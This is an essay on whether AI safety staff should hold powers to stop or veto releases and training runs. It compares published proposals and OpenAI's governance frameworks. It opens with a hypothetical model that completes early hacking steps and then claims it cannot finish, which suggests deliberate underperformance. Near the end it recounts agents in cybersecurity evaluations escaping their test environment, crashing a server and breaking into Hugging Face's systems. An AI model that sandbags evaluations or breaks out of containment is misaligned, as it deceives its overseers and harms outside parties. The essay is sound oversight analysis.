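The following case is hypothetical. Two days before a release, an evaluator on the safety staff is testing whether a model can break into computer systems. In 6 of 200 attempts, the model completes the difficult early steps and then reports that it can't do the task. The evaluator can't explain this. The training lead calls it harmless and says a late change in training made the model give up on long tasks.

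The training lead knows what the change was, has seen many alarming results turn out to be bugs, and may well be right. The evaluator knows how the test works and what ordinary failures look like, and these failures don't look ordinary. Neither knows why the model stopped. The company could check the lead's hypothesis by running the same test on a version of the model saved before the change, and seeing whether the current version also gives up on long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking.

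Training leads and evaluators also have different interests. Dulac and colleagues point out that safety hardly conflicts with the mission on an aircraft carrier in peacetime. At an AI company, a training lead two days from a launch has reasons to hope that an evaluator's finding is harmless, while the evaluator may be inclined to think it is important.

The lead's claim that the behavior is harmless is also about its cause and what the model will do for millions of users, while the evaluator is claiming only that the evidence doesn't show it is harmless. To judge the evidence, the evaluator has to know what the test was supposed to rule out and whether anyone has checked the lead's explanation, but does not have to know how to train the model or what to do next. So it does take less knowledge to judge that safety has not been shown than to direct the project.

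Whose judgment should prevail then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Navaie wants researchers to treat a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests, and considers the 0.1% of cases a model fails more informative than its 99.9% score. The reliability engineer writing for MIRI says that mature industries do not begin operations unless they can guarantee the required level of safety. By either standard, the lead has to support the explanation before the release goes ahead.

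The evaluator's advantage has limits, however. By a strict enough standard, nobody has shown that any model is safe, and Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests could do so for a general-purpose system. Large models also produce unexplained results all the time. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to think that this result, unlike a strange spelling habit, bears on a serious danger. The training lead's knowledge may help with that judgment. And if the checks reveal a problem, choosing between retraining, a restricted release and something else will require knowledge that the evaluator may not have.

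If a training engineer found the result and a safety researcher called it harmless without checking, the same reasoning would favor the engineer. Safety staff will probably raise the doubt more often, since they spend their days looking for such results, but their case for a pause would rest on the unexplained result rather than their job title.

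## How stop and veto powers for safety staff would work

An evaluator with a good reason to delay a release still needs a rule that makes the company wait. Writers on AI have suggested several such rules since 2023, drawing mostly on space disasters, corporate risk management and car factories rather than on research into high-reliability organizations (HROs). OpenAI's published rules give its internal safety group an advisory role, while a committee of its nonprofit's board has the power to halt a release.

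### The risk officer who signed anyway

Hendrycks and colleagues want a chief risk officer to review decisions to train models or expand their deployment. They write that such decisions should not depend on "the whims of a company's CEO". They also want an internal audit team to report directly to the board, and companies to make a positive case for safety before training begins. But they don't say what happens if the risk officer objects, so the "review" could be anything from an advisory role to a veto.

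They also tell a short story about a company that hires a chief risk officer only to comply with regulation. The officer warns that the next model could make it much easier to hack critical systems. The other executives think the existing precautions are good enough, and the officer, outnumbered, reluctantly signs off. After a hacker uses the model to get further into a bank's network than anyone had before, the officer asks for a delay. The chief executive replies that things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns, a more agreeable successor quickly signs off, and terrorists use the next model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

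The story is meant to illustrate a weak safety culture, but it is also about power. If the plan could not go ahead without the officer's signature, the officer had a veto and gave it up under pressure from colleagues. Otherwise, the signature was a formality. Even an officer who refused to sign could have been replaced by someone who would, so a veto does little to restrain people who can choose who holds it.

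### Keeping the halt away from the people who ship

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) call for safety organizations to have authority to delay or halt deployment, with no override by "the same management chain under pressure to ship". Someone outside that chain, such as a board, could presumably still override a halt. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and to report safety findings externally. At each stage of a release, the company would need evidence that going further is safe, so nobody would have to prove danger to stop the release.

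The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organization comes to accept breaches of its own safety norms because nothing has gone wrong yet. Before the Challenger launch, engineers who urged caution had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, which crashed twice. The Federal Aviation Administration nominally oversaw that analysis, and its managers overruled their own engineers. A veto is meant for cases like these, in which people saw a danger and lost the argument. Three Mile Island is a weaker example because the operators couldn't form an accurate picture of the reactor, so a veto wouldn't have helped them during the accident.

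Barkett and colleagues cite Perrow but none of the Berkeley researchers. They chose three disasters to study, while the Berkeley group chose organizations with good records for its HRO studies, so the two sets of evidence are biased in opposite directions. Neither can show how often an independent power to halt prevents accidents. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the drift toward failure works but not how often it ends in disaster, and that they cannot prove the drift is happening at AI companies.

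Kroll and colleagues list safety review that "lacks veto power" among the symptoms of bad incentives in AI. They also cite research on high-reliability organizations, but they use it to support agreeing beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, which has little to do with rank or expertise.

Site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep online services running, is a working example of stop and veto powers. Its main tool is an "error budget". A service that promises 99.9% availability, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up those minutes, the company pauses new feature releases. Leadership can often override the pause, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a postmortem.

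This scheme is attractive because nobody has to win an argument about the next launch while everyone is impatient to ship. But downtime costs the company money and is easy to measure. The chance that a model will help someone build a weapon is much harder to measure, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Kroll and colleagues accept that where a company's interests don't favor safety, the commitment has to come from outside forces such as regulation.

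### Letting anyone pause a training run

The proposal most like the flight-deck rule comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), who imagines in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the United States government directly controls the development of artificial general intelligence. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run at once. The instruction would go through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

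Continuing the pause would be harder than starting it. The person who called it might have to give the compliance and risk-monitoring teams a written justification within the hour, and the board would hear about a credible threat within several more hours. The board would make the final decision. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to present a structured, evidence-based argument that it was safe to continue (a safety case).

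A spy could sabotage the project by repeatedly stopping it in the name of safety. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, which reviewers would have to consider quickly. That would protect better against spies but be slower in an emergency, and nobody can yet rule out that an AI system might improve itself dangerously within hours. The report therefore treats letting everyone pause the project immediately as the most cautious policy, and limits the damage a spy could do by requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour.

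The precedents for these powers are Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production, airline training that teaches junior crew to speak up, and stop-work programs in construction and manufacturing. US law provides a weaker precedent. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that the worker reasonably feared could cause death or serious injury, but that right does not extend to stopping other people's work.

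For planned steps, a supermajority of the board would have to approve the project's progress before and after the main training run, before internal use, and whenever the model received new permissions. So the staff would have stop authority and the board would have the veto. A company could copy this arrangement, but pausing would put it at a greater disadvantage because its rivals would keep working. A single national project wouldn't have domestic rivals, though foreign ones might still be a concern.

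### Vetoes for OpenAI's safety staff

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling severe risks from its models, in December 2023. As the blogger thezvi summarized it in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the Preparedness team does the technical work, the Safety Advisory Group evaluates it and makes recommendations, leadership decides, and the board can overrule leadership. The blogger objected that the company could decide to proceed as easily as to halt.

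thezvi wanted all four groups to have to agree before a risky release, or before training continued past a checkpoint. Each would also have a "big red button" for emergencies. The post claims that such a setup would have prevented the Challenger launch, but that is plausible only if the engineers, and not just their managers, had held a veto.

Akash (2024), in *OpenAI's preparedness framework*, suggested a narrower power. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team could each veto a model's development or deployment if they thought it was unacceptably likely to cause a catastrophe.

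| Proposal | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Who can override it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Chief risk officer, as reviewer | A decision to train or expand deployment | Not specified | Finance and medicine |
| Barkett and colleagues | An independent safety organization | Deployment without enough evidence of safety | Not the managers under pressure to ship | Challenger, Three Mile Island, 737 MAX |
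| Kroll and colleagues | Not specified | A concern agreed in advance to be decisive | Leadership, at a high cost, in their software example | HRO research, past disasters and software reliability |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Any technical staff member | Suspected extreme and imminent risk | The board | Toyota, aviation, stop-work programs |
| thezvi | Each of four groups, including leadership and the board | A risky release, training past a checkpoint, or an emergency | Nobody, for a veto | Challenger |
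| Akash | Two safety officials | An unacceptable chance of catastrophe | Not specified | Too much power in leadership's hands |

### Illustration: four vetoes instead of one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each veto holder catches 40% of dangerous plans and mistakenly blocks 5% of safe ones. If four holders judge independently and any one of them can block a plan, a dangerous plan gets through only when all four miss it. That happens about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so together they stop about 87% of dangerous plans. They also block about 19% of safe plans, because a safe plan has to get past all four.

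Now suppose that half of all dangerous plans involve a danger that none of the four would recognize, perhaps because they all rely on the same tests. If each still catches 40% of all dangerous plans, each must catch 80% of the ones they can recognize. Together they stop almost all of those plans, but none of the rest.

| Rule | Dangerous plans stopped | Safe plans blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 40% | 5% |
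| Four independent holders, any one can block | 87% | 19% |
| Four independent holders, two must agree | 52% | 1% |
| Four holders with a shared blind spot, any one can block | 50% | 19% |

If 10 of every 100 plans were dangerous, four independent veto holders would stop about 9 of them but would also block about 17 safe plans. With the shared blind spot, they would stop only 5 dangerous plans and still block about 17 safe ones. People who work at one company and read the same test results probably share blind spots, so a fourth veto from inside the company may add little except delay, while one held by an outsider with different methods would add more.

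Requiring two holders to agree does better on both measures than letting one act alone, but it would block a lone dissenter who was right.

### Illustration: who gets the job

A commenter on Akash's post pointed out that giving a position a veto affects who is appointed to it. If executives fear the veto, they may choose someone less independent or less perceptive. The commenter would rather have an adviser who spots problems and has to persuade people than a veto holder who spots none.

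Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company considers 100 dangerous plans. An agreeable veto holder spots 20 of them and blocks all 20. A sharper adviser spots 60 and persuades the executives to drop half of those, which stops 30. The adviser stops more plans than the veto holder as long as the executives are persuaded more than a third of the time.

They might not listen that often just before a major launch. The result also depends on how much worse the veto holder is at spotting dangerous plans, since one who spotted 40 would do better than the adviser. The objection is strongest when the chief executive appoints the veto holder, and a company could weaken it by having the board do so instead. It hardly applies to a pause that any technical employee can call, because a company can't easily hire only technical staff who fail to notice danger.

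### What companies allow now

OpenAI did not adopt the proposed vetoes. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group is an internal group of company leaders that makes expert recommendations on safeguards. It may recommend approving a deployment, testing further or adding protections, but its guidance goes to leadership "for final decisions", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group does approve the threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm, so it has a binding say in which risks OpenAI looks for.

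OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The commitment is firm, but deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold takes "a holistic judgment". The head of Preparedness and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the framework, but it gives neither of them a veto over a release.

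The strongest formal power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. The committee can require the company to reduce risks, even by halting a release, under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by advocates who consider OpenAI's 2025 restructuring a loss for the public, describes these terms. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice without pushback. Its requests for more information had also delayed other models.

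The committee has evidently used this power, but its members are part-time directors, not safety staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to support its oversight. If it has none, the committee probably depends on the company's employees to tell it when something is wrong. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as matters of "safety and security".

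Other companies have promised to stop under certain conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organization METR, found that nine of twelve published policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both kinds at the time. These conditions commit the company but don't by themselves give any employee the power to enforce them.

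The company can also change its safety policy. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a statement that The Next Web reported in November 2026.

### Objections, and a stop that nobody called

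Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and said that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Barkett and colleagues cite departures like this as a sign that safety concerns may not reach decision-makers, though they grant that the departures also fit a company learning under difficult conditions. Leike criticized the company's general priorities, so it is hard to say which decision a veto would have changed.

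According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI responded that the team still exists. Whoever is right, a veto for the head of a team would need some protection against reorganization, since a company could otherwise remove the veto by disbanding the team.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had good reason to stop some tests but didn't. AI agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had found ways out of their closed test environment. Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,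 and OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible.

OpenAI has since improved its ability to stop its models. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A faster switch would not have helped on June 27, because the responders had concluded that they didn't need to use one. It might have helped to have a rule that pauses a test when there is unexplained activity until someone has explained it.
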